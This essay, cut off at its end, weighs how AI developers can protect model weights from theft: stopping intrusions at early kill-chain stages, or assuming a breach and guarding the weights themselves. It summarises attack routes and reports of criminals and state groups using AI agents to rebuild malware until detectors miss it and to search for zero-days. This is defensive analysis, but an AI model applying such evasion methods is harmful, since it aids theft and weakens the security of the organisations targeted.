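# Protecting AI Model Weights: Stopping Intrusions Early or Assuming a Breach

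## How model weights are stolen and where a defender can intervene

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A language model converts its input text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program that does this arithmetic is comparatively small. Most of what training produces is in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. They take up a lot of storage. One trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. The American research organisation RAND (2024) assumed sizes of that order in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study behind a widely used scale of weight security.

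A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all the cost of producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Data and research cost extra. To use a stolen copy, the thief needs only computers to run it on and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

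The thief also escapes supervision, because a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off but can't do this to someone running a stolen copy on other machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards, such as limits on what a model will write, are built into the weights. A thief can therefore try to train them away. The same agenda warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage by theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, expect the incentive to steal weights to grow as models become more powerful and cost more to develop. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, which suggests that developers also think states are interested. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, also quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying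 that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

Model weights are among the easier valuable AI secrets to guard, because a two-terabyte file is too large to memorise and few people need to read all of it, even if many use the model every day. By contrast, an engineer can memorise an architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas.

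Model weights are hard to protect because they cannot be kept locked away in one place. Stored copies are usually encrypted, with the decryption keys held in a separate system. During training, the weights are spread over a cluster of thousands of chips and change constantly. Once the model is in service, copies are held in the memory of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. On most hardware these copies are unencrypted, because the chips have to compute with them. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Commercial models must also be reachable online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

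### One theft in seven stages

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a kill chain, an ordered series of stages that the intruder must complete. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The invented case below shows what each stage involves.

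A foreign intelligence service wants an American developer's newest model. Its officers read conference talks and job advertisements until they find an engineer who maintains the inference servers (reconnaissance). They build a document that exploits a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (weaponisation). They email it to the engineer as an invitation to speak (delivery). The engineer opens it, and the flaw lets the officers' code run on the laptop (exploitation). The code then writes itself into the system so that it survives a restart (installation).

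These five stages count as early because the service has no lasting foothold until installation succeeds. Reconnaissance and weaponisation happen mostly on the officers' own machines, so the developer may see nothing until the email arrives.

In the middle of the intrusion, the code on the laptop contacts a rented server for instructions, disguising the traffic as ordinary web browsing (command and control). For several weeks the officers record passwords, take over the engineer's login sessions and spread to other machines. They learn which servers hold the weights and who approves access to them. This spread, called lateral movement, has no stage of its own in Lockheed Martin's list, though it may be the longest part of the operation.

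The last stage, actions on objectives, has several steps. The officers need permission to read the stored weights, and then the key that decrypts them. Failing that, they need a way to read the memory of a running inference server. Then they have to get the data out. At 100 megabytes a second, two terabytes leave the data centre in five and a half hours. At one megabyte a second, which attracts less attention, the transfer takes 23 days. A defender can intervene at each of these steps even if every earlier defence has failed.

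The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives more detail than the seven stages. It lists specific techniques that real intruders have used and groups them by purpose, such as stealing credentials or moving laterally.

### Attackers, routes and security levels

The invented theft follows one route. RAND lists 38 "attack vectors" that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories:

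- running unauthorised code, as the invented document does
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including flaws in machine-learning software
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions
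- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- supply chain attacks, through a vendor's software, equipment or staff
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job

Some of these routes need little skill or money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Several also skip parts of the kill chain. A bribed employee with access to the weights needs no malicious email or foothold and starts at the last stage. A thief who finds a forgotten copy on a research machine can skip most of the lateral movement. Defences against phishing don't address bribery or forgotten copies.

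RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a particular operation, and defines a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professionals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
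| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state's best effort, which it makes rarely |

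The tiers describe operations, so the same intelligence agency may usually run OC4 operations but run an OC5 operation when its government gives a target high enough priority.

Each security level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds new ones, which sit closer to the weights as the expected attacker becomes more capable. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice applied everywhere, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication, and email security. SL2 also confines the weights to servers and the keys to a key management system. At SL3, RAND writes that a defender "must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities", and asks for interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how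 fast data can leave.

RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and on published cases. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each tier, and RAND reports a rough centre of their opinions. They agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and the weaker tiers, but much less about OC4 and OC5, particularly about direct access to zero-days at scale. The scale is therefore least certain for the tiers that matter most for state theft. RAND thinks its estimates for those tiers may be too low, since capable states probably have methods that outsiders have not discovered.

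The leading developers do not appear to have reached the security levels meant to stop state attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same Financial Times report but puts both companies below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report makes the larger point hard to dispute. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in it that state attackers with novel chains of zero-days were "out of scope" for its current safeguards and that no frontier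 developer could stop them.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because the weights came from copies the developer had chosen to share. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

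The nearest thing to a theft by intruders came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Early in the month, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Later, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, reached those machines on October 24 and ran their own program there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). For a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese summary of the company's notice by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies unfinished model weights. None of these accounts identifies the models' owners or suggests that they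 included a frontier developer.

Fireworks blames the first intrusion on a financially motivated gang, and links the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack access to AI models to resell it. The attackers were probably not looking for weights, but they came across some. They got in through stolen credentials and a supplier, two of the simplest routes on RAND's list. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it reached the development machines, according to the summary, but customers' data was still exposed.

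American agencies have also accused China-based companies of taking AI capabilities by distillation, which means training a different model on outputs captured from the target (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because the resulting model can mimic the original. However, the weights never leave the developer, so securing the server that stores them does not prevent distillation.

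The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public.

### Two positions on where to spend

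Some defenders want to stop the intrusion in its first stages. In the invented case, they would filter the email, update or lock down the program that opens the document, and block unknown code from running on the laptop. Lockheed Martin's analysts made the classic argument for this approach, which is that an intruder needs every stage to succeed, so a defender only has to block one. Stopping the intrusion at the laptop keeps the intruder away from the weights and protects everything else they might have taken on the way, including research ideas and staff credentials.

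The other school assumes a breach will happen. Its members argue that a state with zero-days, patience and perhaps a recruited employee will get in sooner or later, so the developer should design the network as if the intruder were already inside. They favour zero trust, under which no machine is trusted just because it is on the network. Because a developer can watch a few servers far more closely than thousands of laptops, they put the heaviest protection on the last steps of a theft, controlling who can read the weights, who can obtain the keys, and how much data can leave in a day.

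A developer that assumes a breach still updates its laptops, and one that concentrates on phishing still encrypts its weights. RAND's security levels require both kinds of defense. The disagreement is about which kind deserves additional money, staff time and inconvenience. A developer that can hire ten more security engineers could have them hunt for intruders on employees' machines, or rebuild the software through which researchers reach the weights so that nobody can copy the file. The hunt would put small burdens on the whole staff. The rebuilt software would slow down the researchers who work with the weights every day, and their time may be the most valuable in a company racing its competitors.

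## The case for stopping intrusions early

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at Lockheed Martin, set out the kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They wanted to counter advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded, well-trained groups that return to the same targets for years. Most companies at the time relied on antivirus software and patches, and began to investigate once an intruder had broken in. The analysts thought this practice wrongly assumed that a response should begin after the compromise, and that the intruder had used a flaw somebody could have fixed. The second assumption is wrong when the intruder uses a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet.

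Their own argument has three premises:

1. An intruder must complete every stage of the kill chain, so blocking any one of them stops the attempt.
2. Persistent intruders try repeatedly, and they reuse tools and infrastructure because building everything afresh would cost too much.
3. Every attempt, even a failed one, gives the defender information that helps to recognise the next.

They conclude that a defender who adapts faster than the intruder gains the advantage, and that "such aggressors have no inherent advantage over defenders". Howard (2022), in *Kill chain models*, recalls that security staff had believed the opposite, commonly saying that an attacker needs to be lucky once while a defender has to be right every time.

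An intruder must complete every stage, so blocking a late step, such as copying the weights out of the data centre, stops the theft as surely as blocking an early one. Hutchins and colleagues prefer the early stages because conventional incident response begins only after the exploit has run. They describe that approach as a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that leaves defenders "inevitably too late". A team that studies only what follows the exploit sees little besides the installed malware, so an intruder who switches to different malware gets past. A compromised laptop may also leave the company's network before anyone cleans it. They concede that conventional response might have worked on machines entirely under the defenders' control.

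For model weights, "inevitably" is too strong. In the hypothetical theft, the officers spend weeks inside the network before they copy anything, so a team that finds the compromised laptop in the second week can still save the weights. The security firm Mandiant publishes figures on dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before they are detected. The charge is fairer for valuable data on the first laptop, because the intruder can read it at once.

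### What a defender learns from an attempt

An indicator is any piece of information that describes an intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- **Atomic indicators** lose their meaning if broken into smaller parts. Examples are an internet address, an email address, or the catalogue number of a software flaw.
- **Computed indicators** come from processing the data in an incident. The commonest is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
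- **Behavioural indicators** combine the other two into a description of how an intruder works, such as first using one backdoor that contacts a certain address at a certain rate, and then replacing it with another.

Some indicators are much easier for an intruder to change than others. Cloppert, writing separately in SANS's *Security Intelligence*, notes that an intruder can change a forged sender address "on a whim". Finding a new mail relay, a badly configured server that forwards anyone's email, takes more work, though Cloppert admits it is still fairly easy. Analysts therefore look for the details that are hardest to change. They also have to check that an indicator appears only in hostile activity, because the address behind an attack may belong to an innocent website.

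Cloppert also recommends analyzing blocked attacks. If antivirus software catches an infected email, the backdoor inside may contain the address of an unfamiliar control server. The defender can block that server and search old records for contact with it, which sometimes reveals an earlier, successful intrusion.

To turn indicators into defences, Hutchins and colleagues borrowed six actions from American military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Their table matches tools of the time to each stage but has no entries for "destroy".

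| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Website analytics | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponisation | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant users | Web filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patching | Blocking code that runs from data memory | | |
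| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining the program to one directory | Antivirus | | |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Deliberately slow connections | Redirecting the malware's address lookups |
| Actions on objectives | Audit logs | | | Limiting bandwidth | Decoy systems |

Weaponisation has entries in the table because its results arrive with the email. A defender can recognise the way an intruder packs malware into a document even if the malware is new.

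The bottom row of the table, which covers an intruder who has reached the data, lists a record of the theft, a slower connection and a decoy, but nothing that denies or disrupts. A modern developer could fill that gap with the encryption and approval rules that RAND's higher security levels require. The gap probably exists because Lockheed Martin was protecting documents that many engineers had to open and that were spread over many machines. Weights sit on fewer machines, and hardly anyone needs to copy them.

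### Three emails in March 2009

Hutchins and colleagues support the argument with a case that began on 3 March 2009, when Lockheed Martin's response team found a suspicious email attachment. The email was about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its sender posed as a real employee of the institute and wrote to only five people, all of whom had received similar malicious emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented in its software on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March.

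The analysts found two more files, scrambled with a simple algorithm, inside the PDF. One was a harmless form, copied from the institute's website, that would open on the screen so that the victim noticed nothing. The other would install a backdoor that reported to a control server through ordinary-looking web requests. The team obtained indicators for six of the seven stages by taking the attachment apart, and the intruder never reached the seventh.

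A second email, about a missile defence conference, followed the next day from the same sending address. It had different recipients and a different attachment, and the sender had reached the webmail service from a new internet address. The exploit code, the scrambling key and the installer were identical, so the team could block the attempt. The analysts also recorded the new address.

On 23 March, an email arrived from a new sender with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and no text. The attached PowerPoint file exploited a zero-day vulnerability, which Microsoft acknowledged ten days later and patched on 12 May.

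| Component | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending address | First | First | New |
| Internet address used to reach the webmail | First | Second | Second |
| Flaw | Known, unpatched PDF flaw | Same flaw | PowerPoint zero-day |
| Scrambling | Algorithm with key 1 | Same algorithm, key 1 | Same algorithm, key 2 |
| Installer and backdoor | First version | Identical | Identical |
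| Control server | First | Same | Same |

The team stopped the third email at delivery because of these overlaps. The sender had changed the most conspicuous parts and found an exploit nobody could patch, but paired it with malware that Lockheed Martin had already examined. Blocked attempts are worth studying, as the internet address shows. It wasn't in the first email, and the team knew it only because they had analysed the second after stopping it.

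One success at one company is enough to refute the belief that a zero-day guarantees entry, but it doesn't show how often the method works. Hutchins and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their method, and they don't report how many attacks got through in the same period. An email that shared nothing with earlier ones might have gone unnoticed and so never become a case study. The conditions were also favourable. Lockheed Martin had specialists who could dissect malware, the first set of recipients were familiar targets, and the intruder came back within three weeks with most of the same equipment.

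### When the intruder doesn't repeat

Howard extends the argument by imagining that Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, has a playbook of 100 steps and that a defender has prepared for all of them. If Sandworm uses a new zero-day at step 37, Howard argues, the defences at the other 99 steps will still stop the attack. That follows only if the group leaves most of those steps unchanged and at least one of the defences works. Howard thinks this is realistic because groups rarely rewrite their whole playbook, although they change simple indicators all the time.

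That is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and it may well be right, but Howard offers no figures for it. Hutchins and colleagues list the intruder's costs and benefits as a subject for further research. So the argument's main premise, that change is expensive for the intruder, was an assumption from the start.

An intruder can also avoid most of the kill chain by logging in with valid credentials. This needs no infected document, exploit or installer, so it leaves none of the files that gave away the third email. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found among users of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, began with compromised credentials. In one, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token, a string that works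 like a password, to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

An attacker who logs in with stolen credentials still leaves some evidence, such as an unfamiliar device or an odd hour. But employees also buy new laptops and work at night, so a defender who blocks every unusual login will soon face complaints from staff. Early disruption is still possible when the attacker has valid credentials, but it is harder to automate because the defender loses the computed indicators and has to judge behaviour instead.

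Defenders also can't learn from previous attempts until there has been one. They can draw on each other's experience. Howard wrote in 2022 that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covered roughly 150 state groups, though MITRE updated it only every few months. They can also put out decoys. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how the company's decoy servers recorded attacks on a Citrix flaw before the flaw was public. As in 2009, investigating one attempt led defenders to something they had not known to look for. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon's threat intelligence team found an odd piece of attack code aimed at a second unknown flaw, in Cisco software that controls access to networks.

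Decoys work on intruders who try their tools in many places. A state running an OC5 operation against one AI developer could reserve new tools for that target and never touch Amazon's decoys. Neither the developer nor anyone else would then have an earlier email to compare.

### How AI changes the cost of new tools

Reuse saves attackers skilled labour, but AI reduces the need for that labour. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group it tracks as GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it, then placed it on disposable servers ready for use. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up the hosting for phishing emails. Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory",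 evade detections faster than defenders write them.

With such a system, the sender of the March 2009 emails could have replaced the installer, the backdoor and the control server before the third attempt, and would probably have replaced the scrambling method too. The team would then have had only one reused internet address to work with.

These agents are limited in what they can evade, however. They rebuild malware after a known security product detects it. An attacker can buy a commercial product and test against it, but cannot do the same with a private list of indicators that a company has compiled from failed attacks against it, as Lockheed Martin did. A private list should therefore be harder to evade than a commercial signature, at least until the attacker works out from failed attempts what the defender has noticed. Sharing the list helps other companies but makes a leak more likely.

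Behavioural indicators seem to have survived best. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique. The intruders used stolen credentials, phishing, and flaws in unpatched network equipment. This fits Cloppert's view that attackers find it harder to change their habits than their addresses. But Anthropic can see those habits unusually well because it can read the instructions that attackers give to its models, while victims see only what arrives on the network. The company also picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such automation is.

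AI can also make attacks easier to repeat. One group in Anthropic's report, GTG-50020, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got it. The group had found one method that worked and used it on all thirty companies with small adjustments. This is a promising case for early disruption, since the first company to recognise the method could have warned the others. But the others would have had to receive the warning and act on it within four days.

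The speed of these operations makes the phrase "inevitably too late" more convincing. Anthropic reports breaches completed in two or three hours, so a response team that starts work the next morning would miss the whole intrusion. This is a good reason not to rely on people to notice a foothold and remove it in time. The argument doesn't apply to automatic controls around the weights, which don't have to wait for anyone to notice.

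AI is also increasing the supply of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, running AI agents around the clock to search network equipment software for flaws. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed previously unknown flaws in a major intrusion-detection product, one of the tools that early disruption depends on.

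In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on writing exploits, and placed Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Anthropic had released that model only to selected organisations, and Epoch AI judged its successor, Mythos 5, modestly better. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster estimate. These tests don't count real break-ins, but they make it unwise for a developer to assume that only a few states can afford zero-days.

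### The race to patch PHP

Defenders have the same models as intruders, and often better access to the source code. If they find and fix the flaws first, the exploitation stage becomes harder for every intruder, including one with no history. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, tested this reply in October 2026.

The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. One of them depended on a request reaching PHP's memory limit at a precise moment (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, also with AI (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

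The researchers told the PHP Foundation privately, and large web hosts began receiving fixes before the public release on 21 October. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details then leaked. British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline until the patch was ready.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after their release. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) says he believes the earliest attackers had either stolen the details of the flaws or found them themselves. Many operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all and how to tell whether the fix had taken effect (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That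 Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers the first 48 hours of attempted attacks on the security firm's decoy servers, which came from nine internet addresses. One attack tool included a version of the flaw's nickname in its web requests, so a defender who had seen it once could filter for it.

The feared wave of break-ins did not come. In late October the security analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoys but no real breaches, and found that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Whittaker attributes this to the private distribution of fixes and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. OpenAI called the episode evidence of a "Defender's Window" in which AI finds flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models, was less enthusiastic and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered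 more than the model.

That history weakens the case for finding flaws first. Researchers had reported bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them at the time, so they stayed unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a small team of maintainers who had known of the problem before it became public. AI helped show that an old bug was dangerous, and an attacker could have used it to learn the same thing. The October fix was also incomplete. In November the project patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

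Other evidence is more favourable to defenders. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline, after Anthropic had given some companies Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. The spending may explain the increase as well as the model does. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already scanned. If defenders check software this thoroughly, it may have few flaws left that current AI can find, which would leave attackers with fewer to exploit.

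OpenAI acknowledges that the number of software flaws being found now overwhelms the defenders who have to check and fix them. Its programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, *Patch the Planet*, sends engineers to check the findings and help maintainers write and test fixes. More than 30 open-source projects have agreed to take part.

An AI developer can audit its own code and install patches within hours, but it has to wait for its suppliers to write those patches. An intruder at the early stages can look for flaws in any of the browsers, email programs, laptops and network devices that the company uses. The servers that hold the weights can run far less software, which gives the developer less to patch and the intruder fewer flaws to try.

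## The case for assuming the intruder is already inside

Companies used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network, where a firewall separated it from the outside, and trust whatever was inside. According to an old saying, a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010), then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued against that idea and gave zero trust its name.

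The paper's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him access to the bureaus' passwords. A criminal syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that downloaded them automatically. He left the company in 2000, but the theft continued until 2002 and exposed about 30,000 people. The bureaus never noticed the theft, which was discovered when one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, checked its bills and looked into complaints.

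Kindervag concluded from cases like this that a company should secure every resource regardless of where a request comes from, give each user only the access the job requires ("least privilege"), and inspect and log internal as well as external traffic. In this case, simply changing the passwords when Cummings left would probably have ended the theft.

### From one paper to government policy

Rose, Borchert and colleagues turned the idea into guidance for NIST, the American standards agency, in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). They trace it to the Jericho Forum, which argued in 2004 against relying on a single network boundary. They define zero trust in terms of making accurate access decisions "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".

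Airport security illustrates the difference between guarding a perimeter and zero trust. Passengers go through one security check and then walk around the terminal, where everyone counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, so passing one check gives a person access to very little. In a computer network, a program called a policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and an enforcement point in front of the resource opens or closes the connection.

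Rose and colleagues list seven tenets, which they call an ideal that few organisations will fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection, inside the network or outside it.
3. Users get access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do.
4. Access depends on changing circumstances, such as the state of the device, the time and the user's recent behaviour.
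5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices.
6. It checks identity and permission before every access, and may check again during a session.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its network and uses it to improve its rules.

In May 2021, the president ordered US federal agencies to adopt zero trust, but progress has been slow. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had still not fully followed federal guidance in their plans. Officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things.

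The official wording has become stronger over time. Rose and colleagues want machines to "act as if an attacker is present", a rule of conduct that can be sensible even if nobody has broken in. *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), from the National Security Agency (NSA), goes further and assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the American cyber defence agency CISA, presumes that "networks are already compromised". These last two are factual claims, so they need evidence. The NSA offers only the remark that attackers get through perimeter defences "with regularity".

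### Three claims in one phrase

People who say "assume breach" may be making any of three claims:

- **Knowledge:** a developer cannot rule out that an intruder is inside its network.
- **Design:** the system should keep the weights safe even if an intruder is inside.
- **Budget:** additional money and staff should go to the last steps of a theft.

CISA combines the claims about knowledge and design in one sentence, presuming a compromise and then stating that "the design must minimize the damage of current and future breaches". A developer can easily accept both claims and still have good reason to spend its next dollar on securing laptops.

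Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of gaining a foothold this year, and that a foothold leads to stolen weights 20% of the time. The risk of theft is then 10%. The developer can afford one project. Better laptop security would halve the chance of a foothold and reduce the risk to 5%. Tighter control of the weights would cut the chance that a foothold leads to theft from 20% to 15% and reduce the risk to 7.5%. The developer should choose laptop security, even though it cannot rule out an intruder and wants the weights to stay safe if one gets in. If tighter control cut the 20% to 5% instead, the risk would fall to 2.5%, and the developer should choose that project. The budget claim therefore depends on what each project costs and achieves, and neither can be inferred from the other two claims.

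NSA's design rule "Architect from the inside out", published in 2021 and repeated in its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), is the closest the official texts come to the budget claim. Under this rule, an organisation should first protect its critical data and systems, and then secure every path to them. In its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), CISA similarly expects zero trust to cost more at the start but to shift investment towards the most critical data in the long run.

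Both agencies rank spending by the value of what it protects, not by the stage of the attack. An engineer's laptop is one of the paths to the weights, so spending to secure it would satisfy NSA's rule. The rule is, however, a reason not to spend the same amount on every laptop in the company.

### The argument for model weights

The budget claim needs an argument of its own, and model weights offer a better one than most data. It has three premises:

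1. A state that wants the weights badly enough will get into the network.
2. The developer may not notice.
3. A thief has to take the weights through a small number of places.

The conclusion is that the decisive control belongs at those places, where it works however the thief got in.

A state can keep trying to get in, so the case for assuming a breach can hold even if no single attempt is certain to succeed. Lockheed Martin stopped an attack that used a zero-day in 2009, which shows that even a well-equipped attacker can fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who studies the early ones can make later ones harder. These figures therefore overstate the danger from an intruder who reuses tools.

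They also leave out recruited employees, who don't need to break in. Anthropic treats state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as out of scope, and a developer that does this can't reasonably plan on keeping every state out.

**The developer may not notice.** This premise can become impossible to disprove, because finding an intruder confirms it and finding nothing can be taken to mean that the intruder is well hidden. A developer who fully believed it would have no reason to pay for monitoring, yet all the zero trust guidance recommends more monitoring.

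The case for assuming a breach holds if detection sometimes fails or comes too late. The credit bureaus missed Cummings for two years, and evidence on dwell time better indicates how often state intruders go unseen. An intrusion that lasts only a few hours may also end before anyone can respond. CISA's latest guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks, reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), reflects this concern. It calls for faster containment, which means keeping intruders from spreading after entry and is only useful if some get in.

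**The weights pass through few places.** These are the stored copies and their keys, the memory of the inference servers, and the outbound links. Research ideas have no such bottleneck because, as RAND notes, they are widely distributed. OpenAI's position in October 2023 fits the premise. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft.

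This premise weakens as a developer grows. Each additional cluster has its own hardware, administrators and outbound links, and each additional cloud provider brings staff whom the developer did not hire. The second breach at Fireworks AI began at an outside cloud provider. If every site has an independent 2% chance per year of losing the weights, a developer with ten sites has an 18% chance of losing them each year. The same security budget also has to cover more sites, so the chance at each one may rise.

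Ten sites are far fewer than several thousand laptops, and the developer knows where the sites are. It can use one well-tested design at all of them, although a flaw in that design would expose every site. It can also keep its newest model away from the sites it trusts least. The developer therefore has some choice over how many sites hold its weights. If it sends them to every provider with spare chips, it loses much of the advantage of late controls.

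Even if all three premises hold, the last-step control may fail. A state that can defeat the defences on a laptop might also defeat those around the weights. The best reply is that a developer can simplify the few machines that hold the weights much further than it could simplify a laptop that people still need to use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites meant to reach SL5. They would run a minimal set of functions, use data diodes (which let data travel in only one direction), and rely on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification.

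RAND thinks developers could build such sites today with proven technology. But the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial service that must always be online and changes often would need something less strict. So the reply is strongest for a small part of a developer's business, while the developer's ordinary public service has to rely on last-step controls that a state is more likely to beat.

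### An intruder with a valid session

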